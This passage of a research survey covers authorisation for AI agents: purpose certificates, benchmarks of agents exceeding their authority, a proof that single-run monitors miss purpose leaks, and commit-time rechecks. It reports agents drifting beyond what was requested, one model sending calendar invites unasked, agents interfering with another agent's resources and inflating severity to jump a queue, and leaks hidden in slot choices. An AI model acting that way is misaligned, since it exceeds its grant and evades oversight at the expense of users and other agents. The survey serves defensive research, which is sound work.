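| Shorter tool list only | 2 | 0 |
| Check on each call only | 0 | 33 |
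| Shorter list and check | 0 | 0 |

Checking each call catches misuse of a tool that the agent needs, such as entering a larger amount than the user requested. Shortening the tool list doesn't prevent this, because the tool has to stay on the list.

A larger test used 176 scripted cases and certificates that the researchers wrote themselves. In all 74 cases with an attack or an ambiguity, OpenPort alone either showed the agent an unneeded high-risk tool or accepted a call that went beyond the request. With certificates, neither happened. Even without certificates, OpenPort executed no unsafe actions, because it diverted them into drafts. The certificates reduced the tools the agent could see and the calls that reached the reviewer.

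The results were worse when language models wrote the certificates. Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, each interpreted 55 requests. They identified the right class of action in 73 to 85% of cases, but the right resources in only 18 to 58%. This is a serious weakness for Maya because the list of resources is the only field that keeps the assistant out of the other contracts.

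The same models also planned actions in 54 attack tasks. They proposed an unsafe action in 50 to 93% of tasks when shown every tool, and in 44 to 70% when shown the shorter list. The check on each call stopped all of these proposals.

In the main experiment, the models wrote the certificates and planned the calls, and the gateway processed the results. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials across all models.

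| Outcome | Attack or ambiguous request (198 trials) | Harmless request (108 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Executed an unsafe action | 0 | Not applicable |
| Accepted an unsafe draft | 40 | Not applicable |
| Completed the user's task | Not applicable | 0 |
| Produced a draft for review | Not applicable | 36 |
| Made a malformed or unrecognised call | Not applicable | 68 |
| Asked for clarification | Not applicable | 4 |

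The system took no unsafe actions, but this is less impressive given that it completed no harmless tasks either. Zhu and Wang count the 40 unsafe drafts as failures even though nothing was executed, because a misleading draft takes up a reviewer's time and may be approved. In 24 of them, the agent asked for a larger amount than the user had requested. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the agent to present a deletion as the creation of a record.

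A smaller experiment used 12 tasks modelled on existing benchmarks. The gateway accepted unsafe drafts in 5 of 24 trials but again executed nothing unsafe. It produced a draft in 9 of 12 harmless trials but completed none of the tasks.

Zhu and Wang then calculated what would have happened in the main experiment if the gateway had put the certificates into a standard form and required exact bounds. Unsafe drafts would have fallen from 40 to none, but useful drafts would also have fallen, from 36 to 15. They wrote the stricter rules after studying these failures, so the rules may work less well on new ones.

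The main experiment had no matching run of OpenPort alone with real models, so it cannot show how much the certificates contributed. The researchers also wrote the tasks and the correct answers. The design is a plausible way to enforce a purpose once somebody has written it down precisely, but so far there is little evidence that a language model can write a purpose that precisely.

### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

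The checks above apply to an agent's calls after it has chosen a plan. Zhou and Zhang argue that limiting the agent's authority should begin earlier, when it chooses the plan, because plans that achieve the same goal can require different permissions.

Suppose the assistant checks whether Orme's invoice is plausible before paying it. It could compare the supplier's details with Orme's entry in the vendor register, or compare the prices with those in other suppliers' contracts. If either check would satisfy Maya, the register is the better choice because it reveals less. But a program that receives only the plan involving contracts, and works out the minimum permissions for that plan, will treat access to the contracts as essential, even though Maya's task doesn't require it.

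Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as finding a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions in the current grant. Maya's grant covers the invoice, Orme's register entry, one payment and one email. The plan that uses the register needs only these permissions, so it satisfies the condition. The plan that uses the contracts fails because it needs a permission outside the grant.

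The condition is only as strict as the definition of G. If the system defined G by tool access, both plans would qualify, because the file tool can open any contract.

When no plan fits, the assistant can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a more limited result or ask Maya what she wants. This works better than starting an unsuitable plan and asking for permissions one at a time, because Maya can see what the whole plan would involve. If the assistant has to explore before it knows which plans are possible, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and asking separately for anything further.

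Some plans are hard to rank. For example, one may read more confidential files inside the company, while another reads fewer but sends them to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang recommend presenting such plans with their trade-offs instead of ranking them. A few systems already bring permissions into planning. Prudentia, for example, uses policies and data labels to guide the plan, whereas MiniScope selects permissions for an existing plan. Comparing whole plans remains a proposal, and the survey does not measure how well it would work.

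### How often agents exceed a request on their own

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built a benchmark for steps like reading the contracts, where an agent that isn't under attack exceeds its authorisation while trying to help. They define an agent's boundary as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data it may read, T the tools it may use, S the scope of its task and H how long its work may continue. A run counts as authorisation drift if at least one action falls outside the boundary.

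| Kind of drift | What the agent exceeds | Example in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The information it may read | Opens other suppliers' contracts |
| Tool | The permitted use of tools | Uses the mail tool to query the bill with Orme |
| Scope | The people or things its task may affect | Sends the summary to the whole finance team |
| Time | The period its task should last | Schedules a payment for April |

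Each of the benchmark's 648 tasks is meant to have an adequate route within the boundary and several tempting actions outside it, usually six. In one task, Priya asks an agent to create a meeting poll, give her the link to share, close the poll after four votes and tell her the winning time. She adds that the follow-up should suit the team's usual style. The polling tool's results include fields such as `calendar_invite_recommended: true`. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything Priya asked, but also sent calendar invitations in her name and saved a summary for later. It listed both as completed and offered to post to Slack as well.

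#### Results by model

Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows six of them, with percentages of runs.

| Model | Task success | Drift | Success without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

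Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of success without drift, although seven other models completed more tasks overall. Llama-4-Maverick hardly ever drifted, mainly because it did so little. Most drift came from reading too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its data boundary in 45% of runs, and each of the other three boundaries in 13 to 15%.

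Agents rarely had to drift to finish a task. Of the 644 tasks analysed, 555 had at least one successful run without drift, and only 35 had successful runs that all involved drift. When Cao and colleagues compared individual runs and adjusted for model family and subject area, the link between success and drift almost disappeared. More capable models drift more often, but a run that drifts is not clearly more likely to succeed.

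Cao and colleagues had three model judges examine the first violation in each of 600 drifting runs. The judges classified about 97% of these violations as steps that advanced the task. If that is right, a test like Task Shield's, based only on whether a call contributes to the task, would let most of them through. Cao and colleagues did not test Task Shield itself, and they treat the exercise as exploratory. The labels were so lopsided that standard measures of agreement between the judges gave very different results.

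Separating planning and execution into two stages did not solve the problem either. With this design, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift fell from 60.5% to 7.7% of runs, but its task success fell from 92.5% to 24.4%.

#### Explicit and implicit instructions

The process that generated the tasks distinguishes implicit instructions, which state only the goal, from explicit ones, which also say what is authorised and forbid other actions. Cao and colleagues give a single drift rate for each model, so their results do not show how much an explicit ban helps. Such bans may also be rare in the benchmark. A reviewer checked whether the instructions in 20 random tasks were natural. One criterion was that they contained no ban, and all 20 met it. The paired test by Qu and colleagues, in which a paragraph about consent stopped Claude Code from overstepping, is better evidence on the effect of an explicit ban.

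#### How far the rates can be trusted

Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and its rates do not estimate how often agents drift in everyday use. The automated quality check accepted a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs. If they drifted less often, another model revised the task, with instructions to strengthen weak hints by using fields such as `suggested_action`. The researchers distinguish these hints from prompt injection because the hints contain no commands, but a field that recommends a calendar invitation is fairly close to a command.

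Some of the boundaries are also debatable. A language model wrote them based on what a professional would consider acceptable. In the audit, 12 of the 20 tasks passed every criterion, and the most common problems were with the permitted route and the definition of success. The finding that capable agents often take unnecessary liberties is still convincing, because the same models did so consistently across repeated runs, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

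### When the extra action harms another agent

Priya's agent overstepped to be helpful. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied agents that could gain by interfering with someone else's work. In each simulated environment, two agents running the same model shared a system. A written record assigned each agent its own resources, but the software let them change each other's. An action counted as a violation if it changed something and the software permitted it but the record did not assign it to the agent. A program identified violations from the logs, without a model as judge.

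In the main experiment, each agent had to release software before a deadline, and one of them started behind. Kanchi varied whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other agent, whether its list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent's release, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain by interfering. The table gives the number of runs with a violation, out of 52 for each combination.

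| Reward depends on | Interference listed | Gain stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent used the tool for interfering unless the action appeared on the list, even though the tool was available throughout. This supports showing an agent only what its task needs, although Zhu and Wang found that agents still made many unsafe proposals with a shorter tool list. The two results are compatible, because an agent under attack has other reasons to propose something unsafe and can still pass excessive arguments to a tool it needs.

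Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs across both environments. When they declined, they mostly cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% of their explanations mentioned who owned the resource. A model that declines for these reasons might still read Maya's contracts, because reading them does no obvious harm. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

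#### Enforcing the assignment

The second environment was a queue of security incidents, where each agent had to resolve its own incident before a deadline. Kanchi compared two defences, a fixed program that refused any action on a resource assigned to the other agent and a smaller model that saw the proposed call and the record of assignments. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. Each defence blocked every attempt and reduced the number of runs in which the other agent missed its deadline from 15 and 14 to at most one.

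The one remaining missed deadline occurred because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which moved it ahead in the queue and delayed the other agent. This didn't interfere with another agent's resource, and both defences allowed it because agents could set the severity of their own incidents. In Maya's company, the equivalent would be an assistant marking Orme's invoice as urgent to get it paid before an invoice that Tom's assistant is handling. The grant covers the tool, the invoice and the field, but nobody authorised the assistant to use them for this purpose.

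Kanchi constructed these situations so that agents would benefit from interfering, and gave them unusually clear assignments. The results show that some models will use their permissions for actions outside their assignment without an attacker prompting them, and that checking whose resource a call affects does not catch every misuse. They do not show that agents will abandon a legitimate route that works, because in the software-release experiment the agent that started behind never completed its own release.

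### Is purpose too vague to enforce?

A sceptic could object that software cannot enforce a purpose. A purpose is a reason for acting, but a call contains only a tool and its arguments. Two sensible colleagues could also disagree about whether "Settle Orme's invoice" includes checking that the price is fair.

Zhu and Wang define purpose without referring to the user's state of mind. They distinguish what the user wrote, how the system interprets it, and how much of that interpretation the company's permissions allow. The certificate records the result as classes of action, resources and effects. When the assistant requests a contract, the gateway can therefore check whether the certificate covers it without having to determine the reason for the request.

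Listing the permitted resources makes enforcement possible, but someone still has to interpret a vague purpose to write the list. The three models that interpreted requests chose the same resources as the researchers in at most 58% of cases, and some of the mismatches may have been reasonable differences of opinion. The benchmark by Cao and colleagues has the same problem, because its boundaries depend partly on unwritten professional norms.

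For routine work, a company can settle many of these questions in advance, much as purpose-based databases do. It could define "invoice payment" to include the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's register entry, and to exclude other suppliers' contracts. Maya's assistant would then use a definition that people had reviewed instead of inferring the boundaries from a couple of sentences. Unusual requests would still need interpretation, and the system could ask the user about doubtful cases. Each question takes the user's time, though, and a system that asks about everything leaves the user to do most of the work.

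The objection is more persuasive when it concerns how the agent uses information after reading it. Suppose the company's definition also includes Orme's own contract, so that the assistant can check the agreed price. The assistant could open the contract for that reason, or to collect material for a negotiation that Maya never mentioned. Both calls would contain the same tool and file name, and the gateway would allow both. Zhu and Wang accept that a certificate does not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose, and a formal proof shows that some violations of purpose cannot be detected from any single run.

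## Purpose violations that no single run reveals

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, using the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. The user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week and lets it tell her colleagues when she is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the assistant runs once on each of two versions of her calendar that differ in a single detail.

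| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for the team | Find a time for the team |
| Slots 10 and 11 | Free | Free |
| Reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each message mentions nothing private and offers a slot that really is free. But if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who notices the pattern can tell from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

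Information can leak through other choices too. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that requests different images in two runs with the same email but different data. A list of permitted web domains does not stop this leak, because the choice of image carries the information.

### Rules about one run and rules about several

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain why such leaks need a different kind of rule. They describe a run, or trace, as a sequence of states, and a trace property as a set of permitted runs. A system satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set. Access control is a trace property because a program can check, within a single run, that each operation matches the requester's rights.

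A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is represented by all the runs it can produce. One example is the rule that the mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. Nobody can tell from a single slow run whether the system breaks this rule, because the other runs may be fast enough to compensate.

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is a hyperproperty about secrecy. It requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Many versions of it are 2-safety properties, which means two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation.

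### The purpose condition

Strict noninterference would forbid the scheduling assistant from using the calendar at all, since even a free slot is private information. Pandey and colleagues therefore allow some declassification, meaning a release of restricted information that the policy permits. Their condition is that two runs with the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised view of the context must disclose the same thing. In symbols, for all runs t and t′ in S,

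low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

S is the set of runs the agent can produce. For a run t, low(t) is the ordinary inputs, including the request and its declared purpose, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, here the full calendar. The function D reduces the calendar to the authorised view, a grid of free and busy slots. The term obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and the function α keeps the parts relevant to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient.

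The requests and grids are the same for the two calendars above, so both conditions on the left-hand side hold. The disclosures differ (slot 10 and slot 11), so the right-hand side fails and the assistant violates the condition.

### Why a monitor that sees one run detects nothing

For any run t, there could be an agent that can produce only t. The only possible comparison is then between t and itself, so the condition holds and blocking t would be a false alarm. Since this is true of every run, a monitor that never raises a false alarm cannot block any run, and so it detects no violations of the condition.

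The argument applies whether a fixed program, a language model or a person reads the log. Recording each run in more detail doesn't help either, because the same run would still produce the same record.

A single run in which the assistant wrote that the user had a confidential interview at nine would still satisfy the condition, because an agent that wrote the same sentence whatever the calendar contained would reveal nothing about the calendar. Blocking such a message requires another rule, such as one that text labelled confidential must not leave the company. Pandey and colleagues' overall policy combines the purpose condition with rules on the user's intent, provenance, consent and delegation.

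The proof uses a strict notion of a false alarm, under which a monitor may not block any run that a compliant agent could have produced. It rules out a monitor that catches these leaks from single runs without ever blocking a compliant one. It leaves open the option of blocking some harmless messages, which a company might accept if it had good reason to think that its own assistant leaks. Pandey and colleagues say that the ingredients of the proof are classical. Their contribution is to apply them to the authorisation of agents and to state exactly when they apply.

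### When the result does not apply

The result applies only when the assistant still has some choice once the authorised view is fixed. This means that two runs can pass all the other rules and have the same ordinary inputs and authorised view, but differ in what they disclose. If no such pair exists, checking single runs is enough.

A company could remove the choice by requiring the assistant to offer the earliest free slot or to list every free slot. The grid would then determine the answer, and a program could check each message against it. Either rule would make the assistant less useful, because it could no longer pick a time that suits the people involved.

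The result also disappears if α omits the choice of slot, because the policy then treats offering slot 10 and offering slot 11 as the same disclosure. The policy is then easy to satisfy, but the colleague can still infer the interview.

### Agents that act at random

Language models usually choose their output partly at random. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, it may well offer 10 with one calendar and 11 with the other. This violates the condition above, even though the coin toss reveals nothing about the interview.

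For such agents, Pandey and colleagues require that the probabilities not depend on the unauthorised information. Let Y be the policy-relevant disclosure and H the part of the context outside the authorised view. The requirement is

Y ⊥ H given low and D(hi)

which means that once the request and the grid are fixed, learning the reason for a busy slot would not change the probability of any offer. One run cannot settle whether an agent meets this requirement, because an assistant that tosses a coin and one that signals interviews can both offer slot 11.

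Running the agent many times with each calendar provides statistical evidence. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) shows that if the two sets of probabilities differ by ε, the number of runs needed with each calendar grows in proportion to 1/ε². If an interview raised the chance of slot 11 from 50% to 60%, a tester would need on the order of 100 runs with each calendar, and on the order of 10,000 if it raised the chance only to 51%. When both calendars can lead to the same offers, no finite number of runs gives certainty.

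### Nine model judges

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, approve or block the scheduling assistant's steps. The researchers wrote ten scenarios with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and ran each three times, for 30 trials per model.

| What the judge saw | Trials in which it objected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Steps of the two leaking runs, one at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
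| Steps of harmless runs, one at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A step that obeys a planted instruction to forward data outside | 30 for all nine |
| Both leaking runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

The judges were willing to block an obvious violation, so general leniency does not explain why they approved the leaking steps. Kimi-K2.6 objected in very few trials of either kind and never saw the second run, so its objections are better explained by occasional overcaution than by its having found the leak. Most of these results were predictable from the proof, because nothing in a single step distinguishes a leak from an innocent choice.

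The results for both runs together are more informative but less complete. Pandey and colleagues report no matching figure for harmless pairs, and a judge that objected to every pair would also score 30 out of 30. There were also only ten scenarios, and repeating them with the models' randomness set to a minimum mainly shows that the answers are stable.

Xu's experiment does include harmless pairs, although it concerns a different leak with the same two-run structure. An assistant tells a customer a personal detail, such as a delivery address. In the leaking cases, that detail belongs to another customer of the same system. The score averages the accuracy on leaking cases and the accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing gives 50%. The monitors judged 40 kinds of request.

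| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, after imagining a second run |
| Two runs that really took place | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

In the second run, Xu changed the other customer's data and repeated the request. If the answer changed, it depended on that customer's data when it should not have. Asking a model to imagine this run did not work, because the imagined answer matched the real one in only 1.2% of cases. The models also needed explicit instructions on what to compare. Even then, their scores with two real runs ranged from 70 to 100%, so a company would have to test the model it planned to use.

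### A LangGraph guard and six published designs

Pandey and colleagues built the scheduling assistant in LangGraph to see whether the leak would get past a guard in working software. The assistant read the calendar, reduced it to free and busy slots, and proposed a time. Before each step, a guard checked the tool's permission, the purpose label, the provenance of the data and the user's consent. The guard allowed all three steps with both calendars, while the assistant proposed slot 10 for one and slot 11 for the other. A separate program that compared the two runs reported the violation.

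The researchers do not claim to have found a vulnerability in LangGraph. The same difference could come from harmless tie-breaking, a deliberate signal or a planted instruction, and a guard that checks one action at a time cannot distinguish these causes.

They also compared six published designs against eight classes of failure. The classes cover actions outside the user's intent, two kinds of purpose violation, two kinds of forbidden data flow, consent for one action, consent that accumulates over several actions, and delegated authority that nobody has rechecked.

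| Guard | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current call, shown to a person | 0 |
| Task Shield | The call and the user's goal | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels on data and what depends on it | 3 |
| CaMeL | Flows of data and control, and permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for secrecy and trustworthiness | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and provenance | 7 |

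None of the six compares two runs, and all six miss the purpose violation in the calendar example. Fides and SAFEFLOW cover everything else, though covering one kind of data flow makes them raise some false alarms.

The researchers based these ratings on the published designs and did not run the software. They gave each design credit for the most it could plausibly observe, so actual coverage could be lower if the code has faults. The ranking also depends on how they divided failures into classes. The score of zero for human approval seems harsh, since a person who reads each call can refuse one that clearly has nothing to do with the task. The finding about the calendar leak is more certain because it follows from the proof.

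Work on two of the designs supports it. The developers of Fides, which tracks labels on data, acknowledge that it does not prevent leaks through the agent's choice of next action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL's separation of plans from data to several agents, reports a related gap. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of a plan the agents follow, and so change what an outsider sees.

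### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

The proof concerns what monitors can detect, so Pandey and colleagues separately tested whether a real agent leaks this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the scheduling task with calendars that had the same free and busy slots but different hidden reasons. They registered the plan in advance and alternated the two conditions. They required the agent to share times in most runs, so it could not pass by refusing to answer.

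No leaks occurred in 80 runs, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate per run, with 95% confidence. But a rate per run is poorly suited to a violation that exists only across runs, and a slight shift in the probabilities of different offers could also go unnoticed. In two smaller tests of ten runs each, the agent refused a planted instruction to forward data and stayed within a narrow limit on what it could share.

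In their first analysis of the scheduling test, the researchers reported a leak. The signal was statistically significant and persisted when they changed the random seeds. But when they read the messages, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their program had counted a word that happened to differ between the conditions, and the policy did not treat that word as a disclosure. They withdrew the finding but described the episode in the paper as a warning to inspect the raw output.

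The test is encouraging about one model on one scheduling task, but it is weak evidence about an agent that works for weeks across a company's mail, files and calendars, where there are far more private facts and more ways to signal them. Pandey and colleagues propose measuring realistic tasks with several tools next. The proof, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the experiments.

### Accepting false alarms

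A company can prevent every leak of this kind by blocking all outgoing messages once the assistant has read the reasons for busy slots. This would also block nearly every legitimate proposal, so it suits only information that the assistant rarely needs.

A more selective monitor could block only messages that look suspicious. How well it can work depends on how different leaking and clean runs look. Xu states the limit as

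accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where accuracy is the average over clean and leaking runs. P₀ and P₁ describe how often each possible run occurs with a clean and with a leaking system, and TV, the total variation distance, measures the difference between them. It is 0 if the two kinds of run look the same and 1 if they never overlap. If clean and leaking schedulers offer slots 10 and 11 equally often, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than guessing.

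Some leaks look odd, such as an answer that gives a blood group as a delivery address. In Xu's test, a short program caught all such cases, but the nine language models caught only 60.9% on average. Xu tested seven of the models with and without an extra sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, and adding it raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Reviewing single runs is therefore worthwhile for leaks that look odd, if the reviewer has specific instructions.

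### Comparing runs

Clarkson and Schneider prove that any rule whose violations involve at most two runs can be checked by treating two copies of a system as one larger system. The pair of runs then becomes a single run of the combined system, which ordinary methods can check. Pandey and colleagues use this technique, called self-composition, in a program named AL-Synth. They found the calendar example by using it to search a simplified model of a workflow for two runs with the same authorised view but different disclosures.

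The search is only as reliable as its model of the agent. *PACE* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents that use tools, notes that a tool's code may not describe which inputs an agent will choose. Instead of modelling the agent, a company can run it again with a different reason in the calendar before it sends anything. Each message then requires at least one extra run, and the extra runs must use simulated tools so that they do not send mail or make payments.

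Random wording makes the comparison harder because two harmless messages are rarely identical. Xu found that monitors told to compare only the main stated value scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four. But when the leak was in a detail mentioned in passing, comparing only that value caught 1.4% of cases. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of these leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases. In the calendar example, a monitor that compares only the slots would miss a change from "happy to meet" to "can squeeze you in".

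### Auditing offline

Testers can make the same comparisons before release or at regular intervals, as Pandey and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This lets them do many more runs without making users wait. But such an audit cannot stop a particular message, and its result may no longer hold after the company changes the model or the instructions. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises the test, whether in an audit or in repeated runs during normal operation.

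### Writing the message from the authorised view alone

The remaining option is to prevent the leak instead of relying on a monitor to detect it. The assistant that writes to colleagues receives only the grid of free and busy slots, without the word "interview", so its choice between slots 10 and 11 cannot depend on that word.

The idea comes from secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens proposed in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). Their system runs a program once for each level of secrecy. The public run receives blank values in place of secret inputs and is the only run that may produce public output. The secret run receives all inputs but can write only to secret channels. A program that did not leak behaves as before, provided it terminates, while a leaking program produces public output based on the blanks.

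Devriese and Piessens tested this in a JavaScript engine with two levels. On standard benchmarks, running the copies one after the other took roughly twice as long or more. Running them in parallel on two processor cores took 2 to 25% more time and 50 to 100% more memory. For an agent, the main overhead would be extra calls to the language model. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), all techniques then known for preventing such leaks without false alarms relied on running the program more than once.

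An assistant with a blank calendar could not propose a time, so scheduling needs a small change to the original method. *Secure multi-execution* (2016) extends the method to allow permitted releases, such as the grid. Devriese and Piessens's proof also covers only programs that do not act at random. For agents that do, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a small programming language with a machine-checked proof of probabilistic noninterference. Its programs can open a separate conversation with the model or clear an existing one, which keeps private text away from the part that writes the message. The guarantee applies only to agents written in the language, and it does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes.

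The separation has to be complete. Ordinary code should produce the grid, because a model that has read the calendar could hide a signal in it. For the same reason, that model should not write the instructions for the public run or decide when to send the message. This separation means the user loses any benefit from the private information. For example, an assistant that sees only the grid cannot know that she might need half an hour to recover from the interview.

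This is the best of the four options when the authorised view contains enough to do the job, because nobody has to recognise a leak. Comparing runs is more useful when the assistant can't do the job without private context.

### Who defines the authorised view

Every option except blocking everything requires someone to decide what the assistant's message may depend on. "Share my availability" does not specify whether a tentative appointment counts as busy, or whether colleagues may learn that the user avoids Fridays. Pandey and colleagues accept that these decisions can take substantial human judgement. The impossibility proof holds for any choice of D and α, but if they are chosen badly, comparing runs will flag harmless differences or miss real leaks.

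Suppose Maya's assistant may read Orme's contract to check the price, and the file also contains a confidential plan to drop Orme as a supplier. The assistant might describe the payment to Alice as "routine" when there is no such plan and as "settled for now" when there is. This is a violation if D contains only the price and α includes the tone of the summary, but not if α includes only the amount and the payee. As with the company's definition of "invoice payment", the people responsible for contracts and payments would have to decide in advance what D and α include.

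*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the agent with a reference agent under the same monitor, which avoids the need to declare a view. In the related work on image requests, the reference agent follows a plan made before the agent reads any untrusted text. A difference between two runs counts as a leak only if the reference agent would not have revealed it too. This suits attacks by email, where the uncorrupted plan is a natural standard. It is less helpful for the scheduling assistant. If the original plan already favours slot 11 on interview days, the reference agent leaks as well, and the comparison does not detect the leak.

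## Expiry, reused approvals and revocation

Maya's 17:00 deadline is one of four time limits that apply to the Orme payment while the assistant works. Different systems usually track these limits.

| Clock | What it measures | When it stops in Maya's case | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | How long the payment service accepts the token | Midnight | The authorisation server |
| Task | How long the assistant has work to do | When Orme has its money and Alice has her summary | The program that runs the assistant |
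| Approval | How long Maya's consent lasts | 17:00, or earlier if she withdraws it | The service that records approvals |
| Facts | How long the circumstances behind her consent stay true | When Orme's register entry or invoice changes | The vendor register and the finance system |

Suppose the assistant pays Orme at 14:05 and emails Alice at 14:10. The task is over, but the token works until midnight. If a fraudulent email misleads the assistant at 15:00, the payment service will still accept that token.

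A shorter token life causes the opposite problem. If tokens last an hour and the assistant spends most of that hour waiting for a legible copy of the invoice, the token may expire after the assistant pays Orme but before it sends the email telling Alice about the payment.

Of the four clocks, the one for the facts is the easiest to overlook because nobody sets an expiry time for them. If the assistant looks up Orme's account at 10:30 and the finance team corrects the register at 11:00, Maya's consent and the token both remain valid, but the payment would go to the old account. A payment is safe only while all four clocks are running, and a job that needs several tools is also limited by the shortest of their lifetimes.

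### Authorisation that continues during use

Many systems check permission once, when a user opens a file or starts a session. Usage control, which Park and Sandhu set out in their 2004 UCON model, treats authorisation as continuing for as long as the use does. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists its main elements as ongoing authorisation, obligations, conditions and attributes that can change.

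With ongoing authorisation, Maya's grant would stay in force while her assistant reads the company's files. An obligation might be to log each file the assistant opens, and a condition might allow access only before 17:00. A changing attribute might be the amount the assistant may still spend, which falls from £500 to zero when it pays. If any of these requirements fails while a file is open, the system can then end the access.

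This works well for activities that take time, such as searching a folder. A payment cannot be interrupted once the bank has accepted it, so the last useful time to check is when the bank accepts it.

### Rechecking at the moment of commitment

A program that checks a condition and acts on it later leaves a gap in which the condition can change. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, that led the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code to do something that an approval did not cover. In twelve of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One product, for example, ran a command with arguments that its approval dialog had hidden. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should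 have ended it, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are evidence that the problem occurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which requires that, at the moment a change becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that change. A justification has five parts.

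| Part | What the system confirms | For the Orme payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is live and covers this exact change | Maya's grant has not expired |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | Orme's register entry has not changed |
| Dependencies | Everything that must come first is complete | Any required approval from finance has arrived |
| Binding | The request matches the permitted one | Payee, account, amount and invoice are the same |
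| Eligibility | This branch of the work may still act | Nobody has cancelled the sub-agent |

In symbols, the service may make the change if

∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

where x is the current state together with the requested change, and C is the set of available justifications. Valid(x, J) requires all the parts that the company's policy demands to pass. Each claim must also carry a genuine signature from the system entitled to make it, and all the claims must belong to the same justification J.

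The last requirement prevents an error. Suppose Maya approves the payment while Orme's register entry is at version 7. The entry moves to version 8, and she approves the payment again, then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. A program that checks each part separately would find a live approval (the first) and a current version number (from the second), so it would pay even though no live approval covers a payment based on version 8. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this error only in constructed cases and found no example among the advisories.

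#### The protocol

For a payment, the protocol has five steps:

1. The assistant proposes the payment and passes on identifiers for the justifications it knows about. It cannot write or alter the claims in them.
2. A trusted program collects signed claims from the systems that own the facts, such as the approval service and the vendor register.
3. A monitor called CommitGate examines the justifications in turn. It confirms that no part is missing, that the signatures are genuine, that the claims match the current state and that the request is the permitted one. It selects the first justification that passes.
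4. If none passes, CommitGate refuses the payment and records whether evidence was missing or no longer valid.
5. If one passes, the payment service checks the authority again in the same indivisible step that makes the payment, so that nothing can change between the two.

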